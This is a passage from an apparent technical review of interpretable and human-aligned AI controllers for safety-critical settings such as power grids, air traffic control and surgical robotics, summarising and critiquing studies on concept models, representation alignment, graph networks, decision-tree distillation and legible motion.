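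*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested such models with experts and lay people. In the expert study, 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images. They saw a model's diagnoses, 70% of which were correct, and its estimates for clinical concepts such as "plaque" and "scale".

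Seven of the clinicians made 93 changes to concept values. Most of these changes maintained or improved the accuracy of the concepts, but the model's diagnoses generally did not improve. Only 14 changes altered a diagnosis. The clinicians and the model shared a vocabulary, but the model apparently weighted the concepts differently than the clinicians did.

Furby and colleagues also conclude that changing concepts helped the clinicians calibrate their trust. Where clinicians changed nothing, they chose the model's original diagnosis 81.8% of the time, well above its 70% accuracy. Where they changed a concept, they chose it only 65.6% of the time. However, the clinicians chose which images to work on, and they may have changed concepts mainly where they already doubted the model. They could also agree with about 70% of the diagnoses while accepting some incorrect ones and rejecting some correct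 ones. Clinicians were right 78.6% of the time when they made changes and 78.0% when they made none, a difference far too small to be significant. Every clinician had the model's help, so the study cannot show whether they would have done better or worse without it.

In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack. An accurate model suggested the right move 98.9% of the time, and an inaccurate one 81.3%. The concepts were facts about the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. This is how often people in the main groups made the right move:

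| What people saw and did | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saw only the suggested move | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Also saw the concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Could change concepts but did not | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Changed concepts | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Seeing the concepts significantly improved people's play, while changing them had no significant effect overall. People agreed with the model on 86.7% of the moves for which they had changed a concept and on 77.1% of the others. Furby and colleagues interpret this extra agreement as a sign of over-trust because it came without a clear gain in accuracy. Part of the difference may come from how they measured agreement. They counted a move as agreeing if it matched either the model's original suggestion or one that appeared after a change, so changing a concept gave people more chances to agree. People matched the original suggestion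 about equally often in both cases, on 76.7% of the moves with a changed concept and 77.1% of the others.

### Learning from judgements of similarity

Operators can often say which situations are alike without being able to list the concepts behind the judgement. Engineers can train a network on such judgements directly. In the example of the three overloads, the dispatcher says that A is more like B than C. The network disagrees, with a distance of 0.8 between A and B and only 0.5 between A and C. A common training rule requires C to be further from A than B is, by at least a margin m. With a margin of 0.2, the loss is

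loss = max(0, m + d(A, B) − d(A, C)) = 0.2 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.5

Training adjusts the network's weights to bring A and B closer together and move A and C apart. The loss reaches zero when, for example, A is 0.55 from B and 0.75 from C. The same weights encode every situation, so the points for other overloads move too. Ideally, the network also starts to group maintenance cases that the dispatcher never judged. Engineers then have to retrain the layers that choose actions, because the points those layers use have moved.

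Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, use judgements of this form to define representation alignment, which is the extent to which a person and a robot agree on which of two things is more like a third. They replace the margin with a probability that the person will judge A to be more like B:

P = exp(−d(A, B)) / [exp(−d(A, B)) + exp(−d(A, C))]

For distances of 0.8 and 0.5, the probability is 43%, and training raises it. The researchers applied the method to videos of robots at work. After training, a robot earns reward for behaviour that is close in the new space to a video the person liked.

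In a simulated task, a robot arm had to push objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. With 150 rankings from a simulated person, it succeeded about 70% of the time, while robots trained with other learned rewards rarely exceeded 10%. The aligned network focused on the objects and the goal, whereas conventional reward learning from the same rankings produced a network that attended to irrelevant areas like the robot's own arm and the background.

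The researchers then collected 20 real rankings for each of three tasks on a physical robot and used the learned reward to generate 200 more. The user judged the robot's behaviour in 15 arrangements of each task:

| Preferred behaviour | Judged good before training | After conventional reward learning | After representation alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lift a cup by its handle | 20% | 30% | 80% |
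| Hold a fork by its handle and place it gently | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Hold a bag of crisps by its edges | 40% | 40% | 70% |

Reducing human effort would be valuable in control rooms, where operators have little time to label data. Tian and colleagues needed about a day to collect 200 rankings for one task. But their method infers similarity from preference. If the user ranks A above B and B above C, the method treats A as more like B than like C. A dispatcher might rank two remedies next to each other because they are about equally good, even though one relies on switching and the other on a power station. Rankings of outcomes would not teach the controller that difference.

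### Asking about a neglected feature

Merker and colleagues looked for a way to detect that a person's demonstrations have left something out. They extend the noisily rational model so that people can attend to some features more than others. The probability of a demonstration τ becomes

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ))

Here φᵢ measures a feature, such as the distance to the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how consistently they attend to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the demonstrations. If this product is close to zero, the robot cannot infer whether the person does not care about the feature or was not paying attention to it.

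The method first uses a language model to remove features that seem irrelevant to the task. It then flags features that vary widely between demonstrations, using simulated demonstrations to establish how much variation is normal. The robot names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations, which count more heavily for that feature.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. When the feature was named, the robot's learned reward improved its behaviour slightly, by about 2% of the possible range. The behaviour got slightly worse when people received no guidance or first watched what the robot currently did. After watching, people often misidentified what the robot had failed to learn. This suggests that watching a controller can be a poor way to find out what it has not learned.

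Much of the benefit depended on the extra weight, though. With demonstrations weighted the same way under all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce workload, and just as many people preferred to watch the robot. The feature named in the study was also always the right one. Only the simulations tested whether the robot could find that feature by itself. An operator asked about the wrong feature may spend scarce time correcting something that wasn't a problem.

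### A common space for human and robot motion

A surgeon's hand and a robot's gripper can do the same thing while looking and moving differently. *HARP-VLA* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to encode both in one latent space so that robots can learn from videos of people, which are much easier to collect than robot demonstrations.

The network learns partly from pairs of videos in which a person and a robot do the same task. It compresses the change between two frames into a short code for the motion. The code from the human video is used to predict a later frame of the robot video, and vice versa, so a code that describes only fingers or only grippers predicts poorly. Training also applies two margin rules like the one for the three overloads. A robot video must end up closer to its paired human video than it was before training, and closer to that video than to unrelated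 ones.

Zhu and colleagues tested the space by taking a video of one kind and looking for its partner among videos of the other kind. The nearest video was the right one 43.6% of the time before alignment and 78.5% afterwards. Matching individual motions was harder and succeeded 36.3% of the time. A robot that used the aligned network completed 76.3% of its attempts at four real tasks, compared with 69.2% for the best competing system, although the systems also differed in training data and design.

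The study does not test whether people understand the robot better. Even the "human" points in the space come from a network's encoding of videos of people, and nobody asked those people which motions they considered alike. The method might make it easier for a surgical robot to learn from recordings of surgeons, but it would not help the surgeon understand the robot.

### When people learn the machine's concepts

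The methods above mostly move the machine's representation towards the human one. That can discard useful knowledge, because a controller may distinguish situations that operators wrongly treat as the same. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead tried to teach people concepts that only the machine had. They used the chess version of AlphaZero, which trained by self-play alone.

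The researchers defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that one agent can pass to another to help it with a task. They searched the latent space of AlphaZero's network for directions that distinguish the plans it chose. They kept a direction only if it contained information that was present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and if another AI system could learn and use it. They then selected chess positions that illustrated each concept.

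In one chess position, most players would capture with a rook on one side of the board, but AlphaZero moves its queen back and regroups its pieces on the other side, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions like this one and then studied AlphaZero's moves. Afterwards, all four found more of AlphaZero's moves, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind them.

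The grandmasters learned from examples and did not need a name for each concept. Dispatchers could learn in a similar way in simulator sessions, by studying groups of situations that a controller treats alike for reasons the dispatchers do not yet recognise. This would probably be harder for them, because grandmasters are exceptionally good at seeing patterns in positions, and players can check a chess plan by analysing it further. A grid controller's unusual grouping may reflect real grid behaviour or a flaw in the simulator, and someone has to find out which before teaching it to operators.

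### Why nearby points are not enough

A short distance between two points does not show that the operator can predict the controller, or that the controller has learned why the operator grouped two situations together. Suppose overloads A and B happened in July and C in January. The network can match the dispatcher's judgement by giving more weight to the season, and its loss will fall to zero just as if it had learned about maintenance. A maintenance overload in January would reveal the mistake, but a hundred situations allow 485,100 such judgements, so any practical set leaves nearly all of them untested.

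Separating different situations is as important as bringing matching ones together. A network that encoded every situation as the same point would put all matching pairs at a distance of zero, but the representation would be useless. Zhu and colleagues compared their margin rules with a loss that only pulled matching videos together. With the simpler loss, the network found the right partner 61.8% of the time, compared with 78.5% under the margin rules, and the resulting robot completed 70.0% of its real tasks, compared with 76.3%.

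Even a well-aligned space does not determine how the controller uses it. The clinicians could correct a concept and see no change in the diagnosis, because a later layer gave that concept little weight. When a person ranks videos for Tian and colleagues' robot, the robot's representation changes, but the person learns nothing about it.

The objection is right about what distances can prove, but the methods can still be useful. They can reduce the number of examples a controller needs and give designers terms that operators already know to use in explanations. To test whether understanding has improved, a trainer could pause a simulation of a new overload and ask the dispatcher which earlier case the controller's response will resemble. Asking what would happen if only the season or only the maintenance work changed would show whether the dispatcher and controller group cases for the same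 reason.

### Trials with operators

The solution space diagram appears to be the only one of these methods that operators of a safety-critical system have tried. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues ran simulations in which 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden received three kinds of advice on conflicts between aircraft. The first kind imitated the group's usual solutions and was the only one that came from a network trained on images of the diagram. The second was personal advice, which the researchers constructed from patterns in each air traffic controller's earlier solutions because they had too little data to train a reliable network for each person. The third came from a conventional algorithm whose settings a reinforcement learning agent adjusted. Because the three kinds differed in much more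 than the network's input, comparing them cannot show whether training on the operators' own display made the software easier to understand.

The dermatology clinicians were also professionals in their own field, but they diagnosed still images and did not control anything in real time. The grandmasters were experts at a game. The people who taught robots about coffee cups were volunteers, and the evidence for common motion spaces comes from robots and recorded videos.

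## Building readable models from graphs and trees

A concept bottleneck model lets people read its concepts, but not necessarily how it turns them into an answer. Designers can also build the controller, or part of it, from a model with a structure that people can inspect. An influence diagram is a chart of causes, decisions and outcomes with probabilities attached. A graph neural network passes information along the links of a network such as a power grid. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no checks that ends in an action. For a dispatcher with an overloaded line, they would offer different things:

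| Model | What the dispatcher can read | What the dispatcher cannot read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence diagram | How likely each remedy is to lose the line, and what that would cost | Whether the probabilities match the real grid |
| Graph neural network | Which substations exchange information, and sometimes with what weight | Whether that information changed the recommendation |
| Decision tree | The exact checks that led to the recommendation | Why those checks lead to good results |

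### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram has chance nodes for uncertain facts, decision nodes for possible actions and value nodes for costs and benefits. Arrows show which nodes depend on which. Given the measurements e, the diagram calculates the expected utility of each action a by adding up the value U of every possible outcome h, weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) P(h | e)

The influence diagram then recommends the action with the highest total. For the earlier example of the overloaded line, it would show the 2-point penalty for switching, the 10% chance of losing the line and the 100-point penalty for losing it as separate entries instead of a single Q. If a dispatcher thought the risk was 20%, they could change that entry, and the recommendation would change to redispatching.

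A dynamic influence diagram repeats this structure for a series of future moments to forecast the results of an action. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) tested one in a simulated control room for a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Engineers built the diagram from the physical equations of the process. It forecasts ten minutes ahead in one-minute steps.

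An operator could check every step of the diagram's reasoning in one scenario, where the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank fails. Nitrogen should flow into the tank at about 4 cubic metres an hour, but the measured flow is far lower, which conflicts with what the diagram predicts for automatic mode. Assuming a failed control valve removes the conflict, so the diagram identifies that fault, compares the possible responses and recommends setting the flow by hand to between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. If the flow stays low after that, the diagram identifies a failure of the nitrogen supply itself and recommends the backup.

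The diagram recommends a range because it divides each quantity into intervals, and finer intervals soon make the diagram unmanageable. A node that depends on four quantities needs probabilities for 10,000 combinations if each quantity has 10 intervals, and for 160,000 if each has 20.

Once the diagram has identified the fault, the system activates a reinforcement learning agent trained for that fault to propose an exact setting, such as a flow of 5.6 cubic metres an hour. The agent is penalised in proportion to how far the process is from its targets. The system shows the agent's value only if it lies within the diagram's range, and otherwise shows just the range. The operator can therefore find out why the flow should be between 4 and 7, but not why it should be 5.6. If the range is right, it also limits the damage a bad value can do.

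#### The plant experiment

The participants were chemical engineering graduate students, not operators. Abbas and colleagues report 47 participants, although the two groups they describe, of 23 and 25, add up to 48. Both groups had on-screen procedures for every alarm. The larger group also had a suggestion box, which gave the cause of the fault, a shortened procedure and the recommended setting. Everyone worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In the hardest, the control room could not repair the fault, and the participant had to keep a reactor from overheating while more alarms came in.

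The group with the suggestion box reacted and recovered faster, had fewer alarms and followed the prescribed settings more accurately. However, outcomes for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were about the same in both groups. Participants with the suggestion box were less frustrated, but their ratings of mental demand, time pressure and effort did not differ significantly from the other group's. They scored significantly lower when the experimenters questioned them about the situation during the simulation. The paper's abstract mentions increased situational awareness, but its results and discussion describe a reduction.

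The two published versions of the study also differ on which group performed better overall. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), the earlier version, reports that the group without AI support did better, while the journal version reports that the group with AI support did. Both versions define overall performance by recovery time and report shorter recovery times with AI support, so the journal version's result is more consistent with that definition. The discrepancy is still a good reason to rely on the individual measures instead of the overall score.

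The support was least useful during the flood of alarms, when participants were busiest. Those with the suggestion box became less accurate, reported a higher workload, and had trouble following the agent's changing values precisely. For the reactor, the agent's recommended cooling temperature kept rising and falling, so participants had to make constant adjustments by hand to follow it.

Eye tracking showed that participants used the same tool in different ways. Some followed only the suggested procedure, some also followed the agent's exact values, some ignored the suggestions and used the ordinary procedures, and some checked the suggestions against the ordinary procedures. Abbas and colleagues compared a handful of participants closely, and those with more industrial experience tended to prefer the ordinary procedures. One of the participants they compared ignored the AI and failed, but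 still gave it a higher trust score than the participant who had followed it.

The experiment did not directly test whether a readable model helps people understand a controller, because participants saw the diagram's conclusions in the suggestion box but not the probabilities and costs behind them. A better test would let operators try an action in the diagram and see the predicted pressure before taking it. The experiment does show that having a readable model inside the software is not enough to keep operators aware of what is happening.

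Abbas and colleagues also used the recordings to build a hidden Markov model of the operator, which infers a state that can't be observed directly from the sequence of process readings, alarms and the participant's actions on the screen. One of the model's three states corresponded to participants who went on to fail. The researchers report an accuracy of 95.8% in the alarm-flood scenario, with warnings well before the failure. They suggest that software could use such a prediction to offer to take over. The result comes from students in a single scenario, and the accuracy figure does not show how many of the errors would lead to needless interventions.

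### Message passing in a graph neural network

Engineers have to build an influence diagram by hand, and the plant's engineers considered a diagram of the whole process infeasible. A graph neural network learns its calculations from data, and people supply only the nodes and links. Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Power Grids*, survey controllers that use such networks. In a simple version, each node u has a list of numbers h, and one step of message passing updates it from its neighbours v:

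h′ᵤ = σ(W₁hᵤ + Σ W₂hᵥ)

Training sets the weights W₁ and W₂, which are the same for every node. The function σ makes the result nonlinear, for example by replacing negative values with zero.

Suppose each substation has just one number, the highest load on any of its lines, as a share of that line's rating. Substation A has 0.6, and its neighbours B and C have 1.1 and 0.4. If W₁ is 1 and W₂ is 0.5, A's new number is 0.6 + 0.5 × (1.1 + 0.4) = 1.35. It now reflects the overload at B as well as A's own load. After a second step, it also reflects the neighbours of B and C.

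The number of steps therefore limits how far information travels. This matters on a power grid because switching at one substation can change the flow on a distant line. But Hassouna and colleagues explain that adding more steps makes the nodes' numbers increasingly similar and distorts information from distant nodes.

#### Choosing the nodes

How engineers encode the grid as a graph affects what a dispatcher can recognise in it. The most obvious encoding has a node for each busbar and a link for each line. Grid2Op, a simulator that many grid researchers use, has a node for each load, each generator and each end of each line, and links those that share a busbar. This makes switching easier to represent. When a dispatcher splits a substation between two busbars, only the links change, whereas the first encoding would need an extra node.

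Hassouna and colleagues found no study that analysed which encoding works best for a controller. Whether dispatchers can follow an encoding is separate from how well it works for the controller. Dispatchers usually think about substations and lines, so an explanation that refers to "the eastern end of line 11" may need translating before they can use it.

#### Attention weights

Some graph networks also learn how much each neighbour should count:

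h′ᵤ = σ(W₁hᵤ + Σ αᵤᵥW₂hᵥ)

The network calculates each attention weight α from the two nodes' numbers, then scales the weights so that those for a node's neighbours add up to 1. If A's weights are 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C, A's new number is 0.6 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 1.08.

Showing these weights to the dispatcher as an explanation, such as "the controller looked mainly at B", can be misleading. A neighbour's contribution is its weight multiplied by its message, W₂hᵥ. If B has a weight of 0.9 and a message of 0.1, it contributes 0.09. If C has a weight of 0.1 and a message of 5, it contributes 0.5. The scaling also means that a substation with only one neighbour always gives that neighbour a weight of 1, however irrelevant it is.

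Even a large contribution may have no effect on the recommendation, since later layers can discard or cancel it. After the first step, B's numbers also contain information from B's neighbours, so a high weight on B in the second step may be due to an overload elsewhere.

Three of the eight transmission grid controllers that Hassouna and colleagues reviewed use attention, which the survey presents mainly as a way to improve performance. In one of the three studies, networks with attention kept the grid more stable at a lower cost than networks without it. That is a good reason to use attention, but it doesn't show that a dispatcher could learn anything from the attention weights.

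### Removing a node to measure its influence

A more direct way to find out whether a node matters is to remove it and run the network again. *Air Traffic Controller Task Demand via Graph Neural Networks* (Henderson, Gould and colleagues, 2025) does this with nodes that represent aircraft. Its network predicts how many instructions an air traffic controller will have to give over the next ten minutes to the aircraft now in a sector. Because it predicts the controller's workload and does not control traffic itself, it is part of an operator model and belongs to the controller's side of mutual understanding. Software with a good estimate of the coming workload could take it into account when dealing with the controller.

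The researchers used about 21,000 snapshots of a busy sector over southern England from the summer of 2019. Each aircraft is a node, and two aircraft are linked if the altitude ranges they may pass through overlap, with a small buffer. For example, an aircraft climbing from 22,000 to 30,000 feet is linked to one cruising at 28,000. The researchers drew on interviews with air traffic controllers to choose what information to include about each aircraft and each pair.

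If C(G) is the predicted number of instructions for the whole graph, the score of aircraft i is the amount by which the prediction falls without it:

φᵢ = C(G) − C(G without i)

Suppose the network predicts nine instructions, but only five when one aircraft is removed. That aircraft's score is 4, even if it needs only one instruction itself. The other three would go to aircraft that have to avoid it. Counting the instructions to each aircraft would miss this effect.

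#### How good the predictions are

The scores can only be as good as the predictions behind them. On a week of traffic outside its training data, the network's predictions were off by 1.83 instructions on average. A simple rule that predicts one instruction for every aircraft not yet cleared to its sector exit altitude was off by 3.44. But two standard methods that treated each aircraft separately, without a graph, were off by only 1.86 and 1.87.

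The graph network did better than the other methods in the busiest periods, those with 12 or more instructions. It typically predicted 2 instructions too few, while the others predicted nearly 4 too few. Henderson and colleagues attribute this to showing the network more busy periods during training, so the graph may not be the reason. But the network's predictions became much worse when the researchers removed its links or replaced them with random ones. This network therefore depends on its links, though other methods can do nearly as well without them.

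The total of the scores correlated at 0.91 with the number of instructions that air traffic controllers actually gave, and at 0.74 with the number of aircraft. The complexity measure in a tool that British control centres already use correlated at 0.76 with instructions and 0.94 with aircraft. The new score therefore measures more than the amount of traffic. Its high correlation with instructions is not surprising, though, since the researchers trained the network to predict them. A controller can also solve a difficult problem with a few well-chosen instructions, so the number of instructions is an imperfect measure of workload.

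Henderson and colleagues checked the scores of individual aircraft only by examining examples. In one, the highest-scoring aircraft had just entered the sector and had to climb or descend through its busy centre, so the high scores seem reasonable. The researchers propose asking air traffic controllers which aircraft they consider relevant and comparing the answers with the scores. Until someone makes that comparison, a score shows how much an aircraft affects the network's prediction, but not how much it occupies the air traffic controller.

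#### What a removal test can miss

Removal tests can underestimate causes that overlap. Suppose two aircraft both block the altitude a third needs. If the test removes one, the other still blocks the third, so the prediction hardly changes. Both get a score near zero, although together they cause several instructions. Testing pairs would solve this, but there are 190 pairs to test among 20 aircraft.

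Henderson and colleagues found a similar effect when they scrambled one type of information at a time. Scrambling the distance between aircraft made little difference, presumably because the network could still work it out from their positions. This result doesn't show that distance is unimportant in the network's calculations.

On a power grid, a removal test is also harder to interpret. Removing one aircraft from a sector leaves an ordinary traffic situation, but removing a line from a grid changes the currents everywhere. If engineers delete the line from the network's input and leave the other readings unchanged, the input describes a situation that could never occur, and the network's response may be meaningless. Simulating the grid without the line gives realistic readings, but the test then measures the effect of an outage rather than the importance of that line's reading. An explanation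 for dispatchers should make clear whether it describes the effect of an outage or the importance of a reading.

### Distilling a policy into a decision tree

A decision tree needs no such tests, because the path from the first check to the action is the whole calculation. Training a good tree directly by trial and error is difficult, so researchers often train a neural network first and then train a tree to imitate it, a process called distillation. Fidelity is how accurately the tree reproduces the network's behavior.

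In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) used a simulated grid with 14 substations, 20 lines and 219 possible switching actions. They trained a network with PPO. For each situation in which at least one line was above 85% of its rating, they recorded three actions drawn at random according to the network's probabilities. They then trained a decision tree with at most 100 endpoints, or leaves, to predict the action from the situation. For comparison, they also trained a random forest that combined 100 much larger trees.

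They then let each controller run the grid in 100 new episodes of up to three weeks:

| | No action | Neural network | Decision tree | Random forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Episodes completed | 3 | 37 | 59 | 59 |
| Average time before failure or the end | 5.5 days | 13.5 days | 16.4 days | 16.4 days |
| Same action as the network's first choice | | 100% | 78.3% | 63.3% |

The tree did better than the network it imitated. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that this is partly because the network was still not very good after training. It still chose somewhat randomly between actions, while the tree always took the same action in the same situation. The tree also learned only from stressed situations, where the choice of action matters. Training the network for longer might have changed the result.

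#### Why the tree does not explain the network

Suppose engineers keep the network in service and give dispatchers the tree as a guide to it. In more than one stressed situation in five, the tree would show a different action from the network's first choice. If these disagreements were independent, the two would agree ten times in a row only about 9% of the time (0.783¹⁰). After the first disagreement, the grid would be configured differently from the way the tree's action would have left it.

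The 78.3% figure is also less impressive than it looks, because the network recommended some actions far more often than others. One leaf near the top of the tree covers 89.6% of the samples and always recommends the same reconfiguration of one substation. If the test situations were distributed the same way, always recommending this action would match the network at least 68% of the time. The tree's top three actions included the network's choice in 99.9% of cases, but a dispatcher waiting for one recommendation needs to know which of the three the network will choose.

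Most importantly, the tree relies on different information from the network. Scrambling each input in turn showed that the network depended most on line loading, especially on line 11. The tree depended mainly on how the substations were configured, and it first checks which busbar a particular element is connected to. A dispatcher who learned from the tree would expect the network to respond to the configuration. If the load on line 11 then rose while the configuration stayed the same, the network might choose another action, and the tree might give the dispatcher no reason to expect it.

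Higher agreement would not remove this problem, as the example of the windy days showed. The random forest agreed with the network less often than the tree did but kept the grid running just as long. A model can therefore be a good replacement for the network without being a faithful copy, so good results are not evidence of faithfulness.

The tree does, however, show exactly how it reaches its own decisions. If engineers put it in service and retire the network, a dispatcher can read off why it recommended an action and which change in the measurements would alter the recommendation. Questions about goals and information are hard to answer for a neural network. With the tree, the dispatcher can answer only those about information, because the tree does not contain the reward that shaped the network's choices.

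#### How readable 100 leaves are

The longest path in the tree has 18 checks. A dispatcher could follow one path after the fact, and software could highlight it. Remembering all 100 paths is harder, and a dispatcher who wants to predict the controller would need to know at least the common ones. Because the tree's outputs are concentrated on a few actions, someone who knows the main rule and its largest exceptions will be right most of the time.

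Dmitruka and Freivalds argue that dispatchers think about switching in terms of which element is connected to which busbar, so they may find these checks easier to examine than a list of loads. This is plausible, but no dispatchers took part in the study. Relying on these checks may make the tree less reliable, because the right action for one configuration can be wrong when the loads are different. In one test episode that the tree completed, it briefly pushed a line above 120% of its rating. The researchers recommend independent safety checks and a cautious fallback for unfamiliar situations.

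### Trees for several agents

Distillation is harder when several agents work together. A tree that copies one agent well may still fail because its partners are now trees too, and they also make mistakes. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with HYDRAVIPER, which builds on VIPER, an earlier single-agent method that makes two changes to simple imitation.

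The first change is to also train the tree on situations that it reaches itself. A tree that makes a small mistake soon reaches situations that the network would have avoided, so recordings of the network don't show what to do in them. VIPER therefore runs the tree, labels each situation it reaches with the action the network would have taken, adds these examples to the training data and trains a new tree.

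The second change gives more weight to situations where the choice matters. The weight of a situation s is proportional to the difference between the value of the best action and that of the worst:

weight ∝ V(s) − min Q(s, a)

For the overloaded line in the earlier example, the best action had a Q of −11.5 and the worst about −90, a difference of nearly 79 points. If the actions in a quiet situation differ by only 1 point, the overload counts almost 79 times as much. HYDRAVIPER calculates this difference for the whole team, so the training of every tree gives more weight to moments when a failure to coordinate would do a lot of harm.

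The researchers tested trees with at most four checks on any path. In two tasks, simulated agents had to cover targets or protect them from an opponent. In the other two, each agent controlled the traffic lights at one junction, on simulated roads in Cologne (three junctions) and Ingolstadt (seven):

| Task and measure | Neural networks | Trees trained separately | Coordinated trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
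| Covering targets, penalty (lower is better) | 122.7 | 160.9 | 144.5 |
| Protecting targets, reward (higher is better) | 8.2 | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| Cologne, queue length (lower is better) | 18.9 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Ingolstadt, queue length (lower is better) | 23.0 | 21.5 | 19.8 |

The coordinated trees did clearly better than the networks in Ingolstadt and clearly worse at covering targets. The differences in the other two tasks were within the margin of error. Trees that learned only from recordings of the networks, without either of VIPER's changes, did very badly. In Cologne, their queues averaged about 138 vehicles, eight times as many as with the coordinated trees. Dmitruka and Freivalds' tree also learned only from recordings of its network and worked well, so simple imitation can succeed. But designers cannot count on it, and a tree that closely matches its network on recorded situations may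 still fail.

A tree four checks deep has at most 16 leaves, which a person could plausibly learn. A team of seven such trees is much harder to follow because it allows up to 16⁷, or about 268 million, combinations of leaves, and coordinated training adds nothing to the trees to show which combinations occur. Supervisors would still need the kind of combined summary that helped people follow teams of robots. Chen and colleagues measured performance and computing time, which they treated as signs of practical usefulness, but did not test their trees with people.

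### Replacing opaque controllers or explaining them

Dmitruka and Freivalds cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that when the stakes are high, designers should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Her argument is strong where the interpretable model performs about as well. An explanation of a neural network may be wrong, and the operator has no easy way to tell when. A tree used as the controller is its own explanation, so the two cannot differ. Engineers can also go through the tree's leaves one by one, simulate the situations that lead to each, and remove any rule that dispatchers consider dangerous.

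The results so far do not consistently support the usual objection that readable models perform worse. The tree did better than the network on the 14-substation grid, and coordinated trees matched or beat networks in three of Chen and colleagues' four tasks. However, these comparisons are only as good as the networks in them, and the grid network was poorly trained. In the fourth task, where the trees fell short, each agent had to account for the positions of all the others. Chen and colleagues found that shallower trees did even worse there, apparently because they had too few checks to consider everything relevant. Many grid problems similarly depend on several distant parts of the system at once.

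Scale is therefore the more serious objection. The small test grid has 57 connections (two for each of its 20 lines and one for each of its 6 generators and 11 loads), and each can be on either of two busbars. In principle this allows 2⁵⁷ configurations, or more than 10¹⁷, although most would be useless. A tree with 100 leaves can only sort these configurations into 100 groups. This was enough for a grid where two actions dominated, but a larger grid will probably need many more rules. At some point the tree will be no easier to read than the random forest, which has 190,628 nodes.

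Neural networks are also unproven at full scale. The largest grid in the transmission studies that Hassouna and colleagues reviewed has 118 buses. They note that real transmission grids are larger, and they describe the field as mainly at the proof-of-concept stage. To Chen and colleagues' knowledge, the largest coordinated team with interpretable policies had seven agents, whereas researchers have trained neural networks to control more than 2,500 traffic lights in simulation.

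When only a neural network performs well enough, designers can still limit what operators have to take on trust. For example, in the formaldehyde plant's software, a readable model identifies the problem and sets a range, and the learned agent chooses a value within it. On a grid, a readable model could choose between switching and redispatching, and a network could then calculate how many megawatts to redispatch. The dispatcher would understand the most important choice and know the limits of the rest. This would work less well for switching, because a list of permitted actions has no natural range, and two neighbouring entries on it can have opposite effects.

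Running a tree beside the network to check it is less promising. At the fidelity Dmitruka and Freivalds achieved, the two would disagree in more than a fifth of stressed situations. The dispatcher could not assume the network was right, since the tree kept the grid running longer.

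## Following operators' habits or explaining departures from them

An operator who can read every rule in the control software may still disagree with what it does. Suppose two aircraft are converging. An air traffic controller would turn one behind the other, while the software could just as safely have that same aircraft climb. The designers can train the software to propose the turn, which needs little explanation, or let it propose the climb and explain why.

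Software that proposes the turn has high strategic conformance. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn use this term for how closely software's way of solving problems resembles that of the particular person using it. Their definition covers both the solution and the reasoning behind it, but most trials have matched only the solution.

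Conformance is not the same as predictability, since an air traffic controller can predict a piece of advice perfectly and still prefer another solution.

### Predictable and legible motion

Roboticists also distinguish motion that people expect from motion that shows them the robot's goal. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) calls the first predictable and the second legible. Motion is predictable if an observer who knows the goal G would expect the path ξ, so P(ξ | G) is high. It is legible if an observer who sees only the start of the path can quickly work out the goal, so P(G | ξ so far) is high.

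Their model assumes that people expect efficient motion. If C is the cost of a path, such as its length, then

P(ξ | G) ∝ exp(−C(ξ))

P(G | ξ so far) ∝ P(G) exp(−C(so far) − C(best way on to G)) / exp(−C(best path from the start to G))

In the second expression, a goal is likely if the path so far has wasted little effort on the way to it.

Suppose a surgical robot is fetching a clamp, and a pair of scissors lies just to the left of it. The shortest path to either costs 10 units. With invented costs, this is what an assistant could infer a third of the way along two possible paths:

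| Path | Total cost if the goal is the clamp | Total cost if the goal is the scissors | Probability of the clamp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight to the clamp | 10.0 | 10.4 | 60% |
| Swings right first | 10.5 | 12.0 | 82% |

The swing makes the robot's goal clearer but its motion less predictable, because an assistant who already knows that the robot is fetching the clamp would consider the straight path about 1.6 times as likely as the swing. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that clarity and predictability can conflict.

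Exaggerating a robot's motion to show its goal helps only up to a point. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limited how far a robot could depart from the expected path. Novices found the robot's goal significantly easier to recognise when it stayed within the limit, but when it went further they became confused and significantly less confident that they knew what it was doing.

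Legible action is a possible compromise between conforming and explaining. Software could turn an aircraft by 20° where 12° would be enough, so that everyone sees at once which aircraft will pass behind, although the larger turn makes the flight longer. A grid controller has fewer ways to do this because a breaker is either open or closed, but it could begin a sequence with the step that best reveals its plan.

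### Replaying people's own solutions

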